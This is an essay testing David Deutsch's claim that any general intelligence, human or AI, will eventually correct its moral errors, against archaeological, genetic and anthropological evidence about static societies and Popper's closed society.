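# Static societies and the claim that any general intelligence can correct its errors

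## The argument that any general intelligence can correct its moral errors

A static society is one that changes too slowly for its members to notice. The term comes from the Oxford physicist David Deutsch. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people learn by guessing and then criticizing their guesses, in morals as well as in science. Deutsch adds that every human being can in principle explain anything that anyone can explain. Together these ideas suggest a hopeful argument about artificial intelligence (AI). If any general intelligence, human or machine, can find its moral mistakes, it will eventually find and correct them. Static societies are hard to reconcile with this argument, because the people in them had minds like ours and corrected very little for a very long time.

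In *You're Not Smarter Than a Caveman*, an episode with Deutsch as guest, the podcaster Alex O'Connor imagines abducting an ancestor from 50,000 years ago and teaching him calculus. O'Connor thinks the ancestor could learn it, since 50,000 years is too short a time for natural selection to have altered the brain much. This raises the question of why science took so long to start. Fifty thousand years is roughly two thousand generations, and nearly all of them lived with much the same tools as their grandparents. A similar question arises about morals, since most of the ancient states whose law codes survive permitted slavery, even though clever people lived in all of them.

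A dynamic society changes noticeably within a lifetime and still lasts for many generations. A closed society, in Popper's usage, is one whose members treat its customs as fixed by nature or the gods, and therefore beyond criticism.

### Conjecture and criticism

Popper started from fallibilism, which Barnum (2012), in a review of Deutsch's 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, defines as the view that even our best theories are, or may well be, false. On that view, people cannot build knowledge on a secure foundation. They start from a problem, guess at a solution (Popper's word is conjecture) and look for faults in the guess. If a rival stands up better to the same scrutiny, they adopt it, though it will have faults of its own. Deutsch and Popper value explanations that account for many different facts, survive checks of their consequences, and have details that are hard to change without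 spoiling the whole.

Experiment is one way of finding faults in ideas, and it is rarer than most people suppose. In the second of two interviews that the investor Naval Ravikant (2023) published as *David Deutsch*, Deutsch uses "experiment" only for tests that decide between rival explanations, and he thinks science seldom has two good ones to choose between. Most bad ideas fail earlier, when somebody takes them seriously and works out their consequences. His example is solipsism, the idea that the world is one's own dream. A solipsist on a bus who sees a stranger in a yellow suit, someone he has never thought of before, has to explain how his dream came up with the stranger. Because this kind of criticism needs no experiment, Deutsch thinks knowledge can grow in philosophy and morality too.

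In his 1994 essay *The evolution of culture*, Deutsch contrasts how minds and genes correct errors. Natural selection can test a variant only by trying it out, and failure kills or cripples the creature that carries it. A person knows what an idea means and can reject it for what it implies, so for every idea people test in practice, they first test thousands in imagination. Foresight also lets people create things that evolution cannot. In the first of the *David Deutsch* interviews by Naval (2023), Deutsch observed that no other species makes campfires, because a partly working campfire is useless and so gives natural selection nothing to improve. The bombardier beetle's ability to squirt boiling water at its enemies could evolve in steps, because cold water already helped somewhat and warm water helped a little more.

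Popper and Deutsch deny that people learn by induction, and Barnum finds this denial deeply problematic if it means that evidence can never make a general law more probable. But the argument about moral errors depends only on the claim that people can find faults in their ideas by reasoning about them, which someone who believes in induction can accept.

### What a universal explainer is

Deutsch defines a universal explainer as a mind that, with enough time and memory, can create and understand any explanation that any mind could understand. He thinks humans are universal explainers, and his argument has two parts, one about hardware and one about software.

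The hardware half of the argument comes from the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run. Alan Turing described the idealized version in 1936. Ordinary laptops come close to it, and Deutsch holds that brains do too. In an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School, he traces this to the laws of physics, which imply that some program on a general-purpose computer can imitate whatever a physical object does, in as much detail as one likes, "provided it is given enough time and memory". It follows that universal machines differ only in speed and memory capacity, and humans can use technology to increase both. Deutsch told Patel in *David Deutsch* that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

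The proviso about time and memory matters because universality means that a general intelligence can understand any subject, but not that it will find a particular answer by a given date. Deutsch mentions the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a list of cities, some instances of which nobody could solve within the age of the universe. He adds that he and Patel will both be dead in a hundred years, which limits the conversations they can have.

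The software half of the argument concerns concepts. According to Deutsch, the astronomer Martin Rees believes that some truths may be as far beyond humans as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that any special brain part needed to understand such a truth would be a kind of computer, and people could add an artificial one that did the same job. He asks anyone who asserts a limit unrelated to hardware to explain why it exists. He told Ravikant that appealing to a limit without explaining it is logically equivalent to believing in the supernatural. He also conceded that such a limit might exist and that nobody can know otherwise.

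This second half is weaker. Universal hardware could run whatever program yields a given explanation, but that does not show that the program people actually run will ever produce it. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar point about machines in a conversation with Deutsch that Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Pinker said that a universal Turing machine could in theory converse in any language and change a baby, but that nobody will get a machine to do those things just by making it universal. Deutsch agreed and said that such a machine would mainly lack knowledge.

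### The five steps

The universal-explainer argument goes from this thesis about minds to a conclusion about AI:

1. Humans are universal explainers.
2. Any artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine capable of every kind of thinking that humans are capable of, would be a universal explainer too.
3. Moral errors are mistakes that explanation can expose.
4. Whatever errors universal explainers can expose, they will in time expose and correct.
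5. So a civilization of AIs would correct its moral errors.

The argument in this form is a reconstruction. Deutsch defends steps 1 to 3 and does not hold step 4.

Deutsch is emphatic about step 2. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he writes that, in every important sense, humans and AIs "will never be other than equal". Haggstrom (2022), who quotes this, is unconvinced, because people have plenty of cognitive shortcomings now even if human intelligence has universal reach. That is a fair objection to the word "important", since two minds with the same ultimate range may be very unequal at a given time. It doesn't refute step 2, which requires only that the range be the same.

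The five steps apply to any system that qualifies as a general intelligence, but they do not determine which machines qualify. In Naval, *The Deutsch Files I*, Deutsch saw no creativity in the GPT-4 version of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and did not count it as a person.

Pinker raised a harder question about step 2, asking why a machine that might need no limits on its knowledge should also need freedom to revise its goals. A thermostat has a goal and never reconsiders it. Deutsch answered with the example of electricity. Nobody in 1900 would have guessed that the way to produce as much of it as we want lay in the properties of the uranium atom, and a machine that could not think about uranium would never have found that method. He argued that goals are similar. A creative system needs values to choose between lines of inquiry, and if it can never change those values, it will eventually get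 stuck. He therefore wants AGI to be free to form its own conjectures. According to the editor's introduction to Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), several other contributors to the same book would consider this proposal dangerous. If Deutsch is right, an AGI must be able to revise its values, but the uranium example doesn't show whether the revisions would make those values better or worse.

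Step 3 requires that moral questions have better and worse answers. In *ep 261 objective morality ii*, part of a podcast series explaining Deutsch's ideas, Brett Hall treats morality as an objective domain, like mathematics and physics. Barnum finds the idea of objective correctness outside science appealing, but suspects that Deutsch relies too heavily on explanation over other uses of reason. The step could work in practice even if the nature of moral truth remains unsettled, because many moral errors rest on factual ones. In the same conversation with Deutsch, Pinker recalled the old defence of slavery that slaves were happy and had no particular desire for autonomy. This was a false factual claim about people, and anyone willing to ask the slaves could have discovered the error.

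Step 4 moves from the claim that AIs can correct their moral errors to the claim that they will. Deutsch declined to take this step when Ravikant brought up the demand that optimists name future discoveries in advance. He said that he did not want to claim that the necessary knowledge will appear, and that people may destroy themselves or overlook a solution so obvious that visiting aliens would wonder how they missed it. He always argues instead that "we have what it takes". He told Patel that unlimited horizons do not guarantee that we will get anywhere, and that decline could begin tomorrow. Some of his admirers go further in online discussions, reasoning that a mind able to out-think humans would also out-think them in ethics. Without step 4, the conclusion is only that a civilization of AIs *could* correct its moral errors, which is compatible with its never doing so.

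Static societies are an objection to this step. Their people were human, so by step 1 they were universal explainers, and by step 3 explanation could have exposed their moral errors. Yet the errors lasted for hundreds of generations at a stretch. Step 2 makes that record relevant to machines, because the more alike humans and AGIs are, the more the human past counts as evidence about an AI future. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* (2026), Deutsch argues that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans, but how reassuring that is depends on humans' own record.

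A defender of step 4 can say that the words "in time" allow for a long wait, but steps 1 to 3 don't guarantee that the correction ever comes. Suppose that in each generation there is a chance *p* that somebody exposes a given error and the correction takes hold. If *p* is fixed and above zero, the chance that the error survives *n* generations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. With *p* at one in a thousand, the error has an even chance of lasting 693 generations, or about 17,000 years. But *p* falls if a society gets better at stifling doubt. If *p* starts at one in a hundred and halves every generation, the error has about a 98 per cent chance of lasting for ever, even though somebody in every generation was intelligent enough to correct it.

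### Ability, disposition and circumstance

The quantity *p* combines several factors that can be easy to miss when we say only that an intelligence "can" correct its errors. Deutsch gave Patel an example while discussing adults who cannot read well. Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin, and nothing about his brain prevents it, but Deutsch is sure he never will, because he will never want it enough to put in the work. Two generations back, some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate to a very alien place, and they quickly learned languages they had never wished to speak. Hall and the migrants were equally able to learn, but the migrants' circumstances gave them a reason to, and the disposition to learn followed.

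People can also be able to correct a moral error without being disposed to do so. Someone in a slave-owning society may be able to see what is wrong with slavery but never feel moved to examine it. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung makes the corresponding point about machines while defending the orthogonality thesis, roughly the claim that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Dung argues that a superintelligent system might know which goals are morally adequate and might be able to reconsider its own, but in most situations would lack an instrumental reason to do so, meaning a reason that comes from the goals it already has.

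Even if somebody does ask the question and answers it correctly, that alone doesn't change the society. Other people have to hear the answer and be free to argue about it and act on it, and their children have to learn it. Deutsch describes the whole of North Korean society as organized so that it can't improve, but he would hardly say that North Koreans are worse at explaining things than anyone else.

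Deutsch argues that humans can explain anything, but he also has a theory of why most societies barely changed. *The evolution of culture*, which he later reworked for *The Beginning of Infinity*, describes most long-lived societies of the past as almost completely static, including in their moral values. The two theories are compatible because he thinks correcting errors depends on culture. In the dialogue with Pinker, he said that every society has to find room for creative people without falling apart, and that for most of history societies did this by destroying creativity. The Enlightenment brought what Popper called traditions of criticism, which pass on the practice of questioning ideas along with the ideas themselves. Deutsch says it would be a crime to create an AGI without giving it the means to join a society with such traditions, because joining one is the only known way to prevent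 such a mind from becoming immoral.

His politics suggest the same conclusion. A passage of the book that Kagach quotes in *The Beginning of Infinity Handbook* recommends judging institutions, plans and ways of life by how well they correct mistakes. Ranking them this way would make little sense if universal explainers could be relied on to correct their mistakes anywhere.

How strongly the static past counts as evidence against step 4 depends on when people became universal explainers. In *The Deutsch Files I*, Deutsch guesses that this happened long before modern humans evolved, perhaps with *Homo erectus*. On his view, *Homo erectus* could have founded a civilization that would now be two million years old. He supposes that anti-rational memes, ideas that survive by disabling their holders' ability to criticize them, held these people back. He admits that we know very little about human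 evolution. If people became universal explainers only recently, most of prehistory is not evidence against step 4, because the people who lived then could not have done better.

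## How old the modern mind is and how slowly societies changed

The objection from static societies rests on the claims that people in the distant past already had our capacity to explain things and that their societies still barely changed. The evidence for both claims is indirect, because we can't test how prehistoric people reasoned, and most of their beliefs left no physical trace.

### Early skulls

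The oldest fossils that researchers generally accept as *Homo sapiens* come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. *Regional variability in the Acheulian to Middle Stone Age transition* (2026) puts them at 286,000 years old, give or take 32,000. A skull from Florisbad in South Africa is about 259,000 years old, and fossils from eastern Africa may be as old as 233,000 years. The Jebel Irhoud people had faces much like ours and brains about as large, but their braincases were long like those of Neanderthals, rather than round like ours.

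Brains do not fossilize, but the cavity inside a skull shows their size and rough shape. In *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018) compared scans of these cavities in 20 fossil skulls to find out when human brains became round. Brain size was already within today's range 300,000 years ago, but brain shape reached its present form only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. In *The evolution of modern human brain organization*, his account of the work, Neubauer notes that the rounding comes largely from the parietal lobes, which help to integrate information, and the cerebellum, which is involved in movement, language and social thinking. Babies' brains become round within a few months around birth, when much of their wiring forms. Neubauer thinks the evolutionary change in shape mattered for behaviour, though he acknowledges that a brain's shape can change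 without its function changing.

If the rounding brought a new kind of thinking, the people of Jebel Irhoud may not have been universal explainers. But the skulls can't date the change precisely. According to Archaeology's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018), four skulls in the sample are between 120,000 and 115,000 years old and the next oldest is about 36,000, which leaves a gap of nearly 80,000 years. A skull from Iwo Eleru in Nigeria also suggests that roundness is a poor guide to ability. *The Later Stone Age Calvaria from Iwo Eleru, Nigeria* describes its braincase as intermediate between those of archaic and modern humans, yet this person lived near the end of the last ice age, long after the rounding was supposedly complete.

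### What population splits imply

Genetics offers a better argument. If two populations separated long ago and their living descendants share a complex ability, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestors already had it. In *Becoming Human*, the archaeologist Colin Renfrew (2006) applies this reasoning to language. People left Africa some 60,000 years ago, and their descendants settled Asia, Australia, Europe and eventually the Americas, in groups that lost touch with one another. All of these populations have the same capacity for language today, so Renfrew concludes that the emigrants had it when they left.

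Evidence from southern Africa points to a much earlier date. *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* (Jakobsson and colleagues, 2025) analyses DNA from 28 people who lived there between 10,200 and 150 years ago. Everyone in the sample who lived more than 1,400 years ago falls outside the range of genetic variation among people alive now. Jakobsson says in Uppsala University's *Ten-thousand-year-old genomes from southern Africa change picture of human evolution* that their population seems to have been genetically separate for at least 200,000 years. Some living San people get up to 80 per cent of their ancestry from it, and they are as able as anyone else to learn a language or follow a proof. The capacity to explain therefore probably predates the separation, which would make it at least 200,000 years old.

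The team also found 79 gene-altering variants that every *Homo sapiens* tested carries and that Neanderthals, Denisovans (another extinct human group) and apes lack. Science News' *Ancient southern Africans took genetic evolution in a new direction* dates the shared variants to before about 300,000 years ago. Some affect brain development, which fits an early origin for our mental abilities. But a gene can influence how neurons grow without having a specific role in explanation.

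The argument's weak point is interbreeding, because an ability that arose after two populations split can still spread to both. Eleanor Scerri, an archaeologist at the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology, argues that *Homo sapiens* evolved through mating among mobile populations in different parts of Africa. If she is right, the separation may have been less complete than a split 200,000 years ago suggests. Jakobsson's team found no clear sign of newcomers in southern Africa before about 1,400 years ago, but its oldest genome is only 10,200 years old, so it has to infer what happened earlier.

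Finds from the Matjes River Rock Shelter, on South Africa's south coast, make it unlikely that the San acquired the capacity from those newcomers. The site has five layers, from about 10,000 to 1,500 years ago. The people of each period made tools in their own way, though they were almost identical genetically throughout. They may have invented the new methods or learned them from neighbours, but either way they did so before the newcomers arrived.

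### Was there a late genetic change?

Richard Klein, a palaeoanthropologist at Stanford, thinks the decisive change came about 50,000 years ago. Before then, he argues, people who looked modern behaved much like Neanderthals. Art, ornaments and finely shaped bone tools then became common quite suddenly, and Klein attributes this to a mutation that reorganized the brain and perhaps made fully modern speech possible. *Karl Pribram, the James Arthur Lectures, and What Makes Us Human* also argues for a leap. It treats the earlier blades, ground pigments and long-distance exchange of materials as economic activities that required complex thinking but not symbols.

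Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks had replied to this kind of view in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000). They argued that archaeologists had mistaken a European pattern for a human one. Modern people reached Europe late and brought a whole set of skills with them, which makes the change there look abrupt. In Africa the same skills appear tens of thousands of years earlier, at scattered places and times. At Blombos Cave in South Africa, for example, people were piercing shells for necklaces and cutting a pattern of crossed lines into a piece of ochre some 70,000 years ago, about 20,000 years before the mutation Klein proposed.

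In *The Revolution That Still Isn't* (2023), Scerri and Manuel Will reject the sudden revolution and also doubt that modern behaviour built up steadily across Africa. Innovations appeared in some regions but not others, lasted for a while and often vanished. Scerri and Will don't link this pattern to a simple change in the brain, and think that people with similar abilities used them differently in different circumstances. Many archaeologists now distrust the old checklist of "modern behaviours", and *Multi-scalar Analysis of a Southern African Assemblage* (2025) calls it largely discredited.

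*The emergence of genetic variants linked to brain and cognitive traits* (2025) found that variants associated with brain size and intelligence tend to be younger than variants associated with other traits. This doesn't support Klein, because researchers find such associations by comparing people who carry a variant with people who don't. Some people who lack the variant are still capable of explanation, so it can't be what gave humans that ability.

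Still, the human genome has kept changing. *Colin Renfrew as a vector for misinformation* (Khan, 2009) attacks Renfrew for suggesting that it hadn't changed for 50,000 years. Well-known counterexamples include the ability of some adults to digest milk. But the population-split argument requires only that the parts of the genome that people need in order to explain things stayed the same.

The early date seems more likely, though the choice matters less for step 4 than one might expect. If Klein is right, people with fully modern minds still lived for about 40,000 years, or 1,600 generations, before the first farming villages. If such minds are 200,000 years old, the figure is over 7,500 generations.

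### The sapient paradox

In *Archaeological Evidence for Mind* (2013), Renfrew observes that *Homo sapiens* emerged about 200,000 years ago, yet he finds few radical changes in behaviour before people began to farm, less than 11,000 years ago. He asks, "So what took so long?" and calls this puzzle the sapient paradox.

The table lists some landmarks. The dates down to the Still Bay points come from *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026), and the later ones come from Renfrew.

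| Years ago | Innovation |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Earliest known stone tools, at Lomekwi in Kenya |
| 1.75 million | Hand-axes and other tools flaked on both faces |
| 1.5 million | Regular manufacture of bone tools |
| 780,000 at the latest | Use of fire |
| 400,000 at the latest | Wooden structures, digging sticks and spears |
| 320,000–280,000 | Levallois flaking, in which the maker shapes a stone so that the next flake comes off in a planned form |
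| 77,000–70,000 | Still Bay stone points in southern Africa |
| 70,000 | Shell necklaces and incised ochre at Blombos |
| More than 30,000 | Paintings in the Chauvet cave in France |
| 11,000 | Settled villages in western Asia, and soon afterwards farming |
| Just under 6,000 | First cities in Mesopotamia, and soon afterwards writing |
| 2,600 | Coins |

People made hand-axes for more than a million years, but for most of that time the makers were other human species, who perhaps could not have done better. The table's entries relevant to step 4 begin with Levallois flaking, at about the time of Jebel Irhoud. The table lists nothing for roughly the next 200,000 years, although a longer one would include some regional innovations. Five of its last six entries fall within the past 70,000 years.

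Farming spread so slowly that few people living through the change could have noticed it. The historian Ian Morris (2022), in *Stop making sense*, reports that domesticated plants in the Near East took about three thousand years, or 120 generations, to go from under 20 per cent of the plant remains at archaeological sites to over 80 per cent. People had tried cultivating plants as early as 21,000 BC, but had often gone back to wild foods. By Deutsch's definition, the agricultural revolution took place largely in static societies.

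Renfrew's answer to the paradox is that some concepts depend on practical experience. Stone cubes found in the cities of the Indus Valley served as standard weights, and he argues that nobody could have thought of a unit of weight without first holding things in both hands and feeling them balance. Similarly, settled people with houses, herds and stored grain had reason to develop ideas of property and inheritance that wandering hunters rarely needed. If he is right, universal explainers could go without an idea for a very long time because nothing in their lives suggested it. This is compatible with step 1, but it makes step 4 depend on what people are doing.

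### Measuring the pace of change

A list of landmarks is a poor measure of the speed of cultural change, because whoever draws it up decides what counts as a landmark. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) compared 573 rates of change in human artefacts with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals. The artefact rates came from published studies of measurements such as arrowhead length, pot thickness and house-floor depth, mostly in North America.

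He expressed them all in darwins, a unit that biologists use for the speed of evolution. If a feature has average size *x*₁ at one time and *x*₂ at a later time, and *t* is the interval in millions of years, its rate is

|ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁| / *t*.

The measure uses logarithms, so a 10 per cent change counts the same for a bead as for a longhouse. For example, if the arrowheads at a site grow from 40 to 44 millimetres in 200 years, the rate is about 477 darwins.

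For both artefacts and animals, the measured rate of change falls as the interval gets longer, so Perreault couldn't just average the rates. One reason for the fall is that change often reverses. Arrowheads may get longer for a century and shorter in the next, and comparing only the beginning and the end misses most of the change. Another is that many features settle near a size that works and stay there, so the same change is divided by a longer time. Perreault therefore fitted a line to each set of rates and compared the two at equal intervals. Over one year, artefacts typically change by 2.2 per cent and animals by 1.4 per cent. Over a thousand years, artefacts change by about 42 per cent and animals by about 6 per cent.

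So culture changes faster than bodies do, even in societies that look static, but it may still have changed too slowly for anyone to notice. Perreault's line implies a change of about 11 per cent over fifty years, and a potter whose rims were 11 per cent thicker than her grandmother's would probably not have realised.

The dependence on interval also helps explain why change in the remote past looks so slow. The older the remains, the fewer survive and the further apart in time the dated samples are. Perreault thinks this could partly explain why change seems to have sped up towards the present. It can hardly be the whole explanation, because longer gaps between samples would hide reversals and short-lived fashions but not changes as large as the growth of cities.

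The sizes of these objects mostly wandered, so little of the change added up. An arrowhead that kept growing at the one-year rate for a thousand years would end up about three and a half billion times as long, but it actually ends up about 42 per cent longer or shorter. On Perreault's line, total change grows roughly as the 0.4 power of time, slightly slower than the square-root growth of a purely random walk.

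Perreault says it is unclear whether his results on artifacts such as pots and arrowheads extend to social norms, institutions or political structures. He also suspects that he underestimated the fastest changes, because archaeologists who find a sudden break in style often can't tell whether people changed their habits or other people replaced them.

Size may also be a poor guide to the growth of knowledge. The biologist Armand Leroi and his colleagues applied similar methods to modern products such as pop songs and cars, and found rates of change much like those of animals. Leroi told Inside Science that computers, for which his team had no data, would almost certainly change very fast. Perreault objected that the animals in the comparison breed about once a year, and that a fair test would use a species with generations as long as ours. Whoever is right, we can't use a measure to distinguish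 static societies from dynamic ones if modern songs look about as changeable as finches' beaks on it.

### What archaeologists cannot see

Key warns that archaeological sites very rarely capture the true range of past culture in either time or space. Stone survives, but wood, hide and fibre seldom do, so a better net or a better way to carry a baby would usually leave no trace.

Talk leaves even less physical evidence. Elias (2012), in *Origins of Human Innovation and Creativity*, reports the archaeologist Clive Gamble's view that early humans may have been enormously creative in dealing with one another while their stone tools stayed the same for hundreds of generations. Gamble thinks complex social life came well before complex artefacts. If so, unchanging tools are weak evidence that early humans lacked creativity in their social lives.

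This is a serious gap for the argument about moral errors. Archaeologists can infer some rules from objects. Standard weights imply agreed measures, and a locked storeroom implies that somebody had a right to keep others out. But archaeologists can't tell whether people ever argued about the fairness of a rule. There is almost no direct evidence of what people thought was wrong before writing began about 5,000 years ago. For most of human history, therefore, Deutsch's statement that moral values in most long-lived societies were nearly static is an inference from tools and from societies that somebody later described. That inference is reasonable if the same habits of mind hold back both technical and moral change, but not if people can be conservative about their tools while experimenting with how they live.

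### Graeber and Wengrow's political experiments

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow describe the world before farming as one of bold experiments, "resembling a carnival parade of political forms". They reject the familiar story in which small bands of equals gave way to chiefs, then farming, then kings.

Some of Graeber and Wengrow's best evidence comes from societies that changed their government with the seasons. In the nineteenth century, the Cheyenne and their neighbours on the Great Plains spent most of the year in tiny bands with no chiefs. When they gathered each autumn to hunt bison, they appointed chiefs and a police force that could whip offenders, destroy their property and even kill those who resisted. They dissolved this government after the hunt. Graeber and Wengrow see something similar in the rich graves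 of Ice Age Europe, which are between 34,000 and 15,000 years old. Some of the dead were buried with thousands of ivory beads and what look like sceptres, and a surprising number had unusual bodies, including hunched backs and dwarfism. They are unlikely to have been a hereditary nobility, and Graeber and Wengrow suggest they were "play kings", people with odd gifts who held power for a while and then lost it.

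They also point to foragers who built monuments. Hunter-gatherers began carving the great stone pillars of Göbekli Tepe, near the border of Turkey and Syria, by 9500 BC. They say that even some of the first cities had no rulers. They conclude from all this that people have long been able to choose their political arrangements, and that we have lost sight of this freedom.

Morris accepts most of the facts but disputes the conclusion. He belongs to the school that Graeber and Wengrow attack, which explains social change by a process somewhat like natural selection. The Shoshone of the dry Great Basin also lived in family groups for most of the year, and put "rabbit bosses" in charge of large hunts. When the rabbits stopped running, nobody needed a boss, and there wasn't enough food to keep the group together anyway. Morris sees this as adaptation to circumstances, which theorists of cultural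 evolution described decades ago. The rich Ice Age graves come overwhelmingly from places very well suited to ambushing mammoth and reindeer, where there was enough food to support ambitious leaders.

He also objects that foragers built monuments rarely and on a smaller scale than farmers did. At Stonehenge, foragers put up a row of large posts, while England's early farmers built tens of thousands of long barrows and earthwork enclosures. He points out, too, that Graeber and Wengrow first call self-government in the Mesopotamian city of Uruk "speculative" but later write of it as established.

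Morris is persuasive about the hunts, but his dispute with Graeber and Wengrow is about why political forms changed, and step 4 depends on whether anyone learned from the changes. A people who appoint chiefs every November and dismiss them every spring change their political system twice a year. If their grandchildren do exactly the same, the society is still static in Deutsch's sense, because the seasonal switch is itself a custom that hasn't changed.

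Even so, such people knew from experience that a group can live with chiefs or without them, so it is hard to believe that they all took their political order for a law of nature. Graeber and Wengrow also cite the Nuer of South Sudan, who in a crisis might listen to an eccentric as a prophet, even one who proposed an entirely different way of living. If Ice Age societies had similar figures, some people made guesses about how to live and others sometimes listened. But the Plains and the Nuer are recent cases. They can show only that foragers and herders are capable of this, which the universal-explainer argument already assumes.

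### Change that seldom accumulated

Techniques changed slowly on average over thousands of years, but with bursts of invention and repeated reversals along the way. People at Matjes River changed their tools several times without any newcomers arriving, and the artefacts Perreault studied changed far faster than animals' bodies do.

The evidence best fits the view that changes seldom built on one another. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) describes the alternative, known as the ratchet effect, in which people keep what earlier generations devised and add to it until they have skills that no single person could have invented. In the Stone Age this accumulation often failed. People in southern Africa made Still Bay points for about 7,000 years and then stopped. Ice Age painters decorated caves in France and Spain for thousands of years before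 the tradition disappeared. Renfrew notes that later generations seem to have lost some innovations, and Scerri and Will find long periods in Africa in which little accumulated.

Some techniques did build up during the Stone Age. By a quarter of a million years ago, according to a chapter that Elias summarizes, people were combining shafts, stone blades, bindings and glue into a single weapon. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige 2022) compared the complexity of stone tools with that of tools made by other primates to date the beginning of cumulative culture, and a later paper by Paige and Perreault put it at around 600,000 years ago. For most of the Stone Age, though, gains barely exceeded losses, perhaps partly because populations were small.

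The claim has to be weaker for morals, because prehistoric people may have corrected many moral errors that we will never hear about, and their descendants may have forgotten the corrections. That possibility does little to support step 4, which requires people to keep their corrections as well as make them. The evidence is best for techniques, where people had new ideas fairly often but had much more trouble keeping them.

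## Popper's closed society and the evidence from anthropology

In chapter 10 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper proposed an explanation for why people who could criticize their customs so rarely did. He thought members of tribal societies did not see customs as something people had made, so it did not occur to them to change them. Nobody can check this theory against prehistory, but anthropologists have lived in roughly the sort of society Popper meant and recorded how people there reason when events contradict their beliefs.

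### Custom taken for natural law

Popper held that members of a closed society do not distinguish, as most people today do, between natural facts, such as the sunrise, and social rules, such as shops closing on Sundays. In his account, they expect breaking a marriage rule to bring disaster much as they expect a dropped stone to fall, and they often believe that the same supernatural will causes both. He called this attitude magical and thought it went together with rigid tribal customs. Nearly everything they do is governed by taboos, which are prohibitions that people obey without asking for a reason.

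Popper modelled the closed society on the early Greek tribes, which he compared with the Maori and other Polynesians. He conceded that tribal ways of life vary considerably and that they change. But he thought the changes were infrequent and resembled religious conversions or the arrival of new taboos, rather than reasoned attempts to improve matters. A member of such a society may need great courage to do what is right, but seldom doubts what that is. Popper concluded that this form of life contains "nothing really equivalent to moral problems".

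If Popper was right, step 4 of the universal-explainer argument fails at the start, because people cannot correct an error until somebody sees a problem. In his closed society, slavery and caste seem natural, at least to the rulers, in the sense that nobody can question them. He remarks that slaves need not create a fundamentally different problem from domesticated animals. Such a society could be full of able reasoners, and the chance *p* that somebody exposes the error would still be close to zero in every generation.

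In an open society, individuals face personal decisions about how to live. It also has taboos, such as those Popper mentions about food and politeness. But people make up their own minds in a growing area between the taboos and the laws of the state, and their decisions can change both. Popper saw this beginning among the Greeks, when the town planner Hippodamus, the historian Herodotus and the Sophists, who taught argument for a fee, came to treat the best constitution as open to discussion.

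Others had made similar claims before Popper. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill blamed the "despotism of custom" for what he took to be thousands of years of stagnation in China. The journalist Walter Bagehot, in *Physics and Politics* (1872), thought that early peoples had needed a hard "cake of custom" to hold together, and that only a few broke out of it, by learning to govern through discussion. The words "closed" and "open" come from the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who in 1932 contrasted a morality that binds a group against outsiders with one that embraces all humanity. Popper instead used the words to contrast uncritical and critical attitudes to custom.

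### The strain of civilization

According to Popper, Greek tribal life began to break down when the landowning families grew too numerous for their land. They sent out colonies, the colonists met foreigners, and trade created a class of people who lived by their own initiative. Close contact with other tribes weakened people's feeling that their own tribe's customs were necessary. By the sixth century BC this had led to revolutions, to attempts to restore the old order by force, and to what Popper calls the invention of critical discussion.

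The breakdown of the closed society caused what Popper called the strain of civilization. People had to think about matters that custom used to settle, take responsibility for the results, and do without some of the company and certainty of the tribe. Popper compares the effect to that of a family break-up on children. The privileged felt the strain most, but people who had gained from the change were also frightened and often reluctant to exploit their victories.

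So some Greeks wanted to return to tribal society. In about 457 BC, some Athenian oligarchs secretly approached a Spartan army, hoping it would overthrow the democracy and stop the building of the walls that joined Athens to its harbours. More than a century later, Aristotle reported that oligarchs in some cities still swore an oath to be enemies of the people. Sparta itself tried to stop all change. It shut out foreign influences and ideas of equality, and avoided depending on trade. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* adds that the Spartans censored their citizens and strictly limited their contact with foreigners.

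Popper grants that Plato saw the strain clearly and sincerely wanted to relieve it, but he thinks Plato's cure was terrible. In the *Republic*, the philosophers who establish the ideal city send everyone over ten to the country so that they can raise the children free of their parents' habits.

Popper offers this history as a point of view for making sense of the material and claims no scientific status for it. Classicists complained that he used slanted translations of Plato and missed Plato's irony, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that they exposed errors in his scholarship. Still, the Spartan case shows a distinction that his general description of closed societies obscures. The Spartans knew that other Greeks lived differently, which is why they tried so hard to keep foreign ideas out. Popper says that an artificially arrested closed society "cannot equal the genuine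 article". A society may therefore lack criticism because no alternative occurs to anyone or because somebody is keeping the alternatives away, and these situations need different explanations.

### The tradition of questioning

If critical discussion was an invention, people had to pass it on like any other. Popper discussed this in "Towards a Rational Theory of Tradition", a lecture to a society of rationalists, published in 1949. He told his audience, many of whom thought of reason as the opposite of tradition, that they had learned from other people to judge everything with their own brains.

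According to Popper, the early Greek philosophers did something new when they told a story about nature and then asked their listeners whether they could think of a better one. Myth-makers had always tried to explain nature. They said that a storm came because Zeus was angry, and Popper thought this easier to understand than a scientific account of thunder. The philosophers' own explanations were not so different at first, and he called them myths too.

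Popper describes this as one tradition added to another. In a first-order tradition people hand down a story, and in a second-order tradition they also hand down the habit of questioning it. Critical Rationalism's *Notes on Karl Popper's "Towards a Rational Theory of Tradition"* explain that, in his view, people had always looked at the world, but rival stories gave them a reason to look for facts that would count against one of them. As people tested the stories this way, the stories gradually came to fit the world better.

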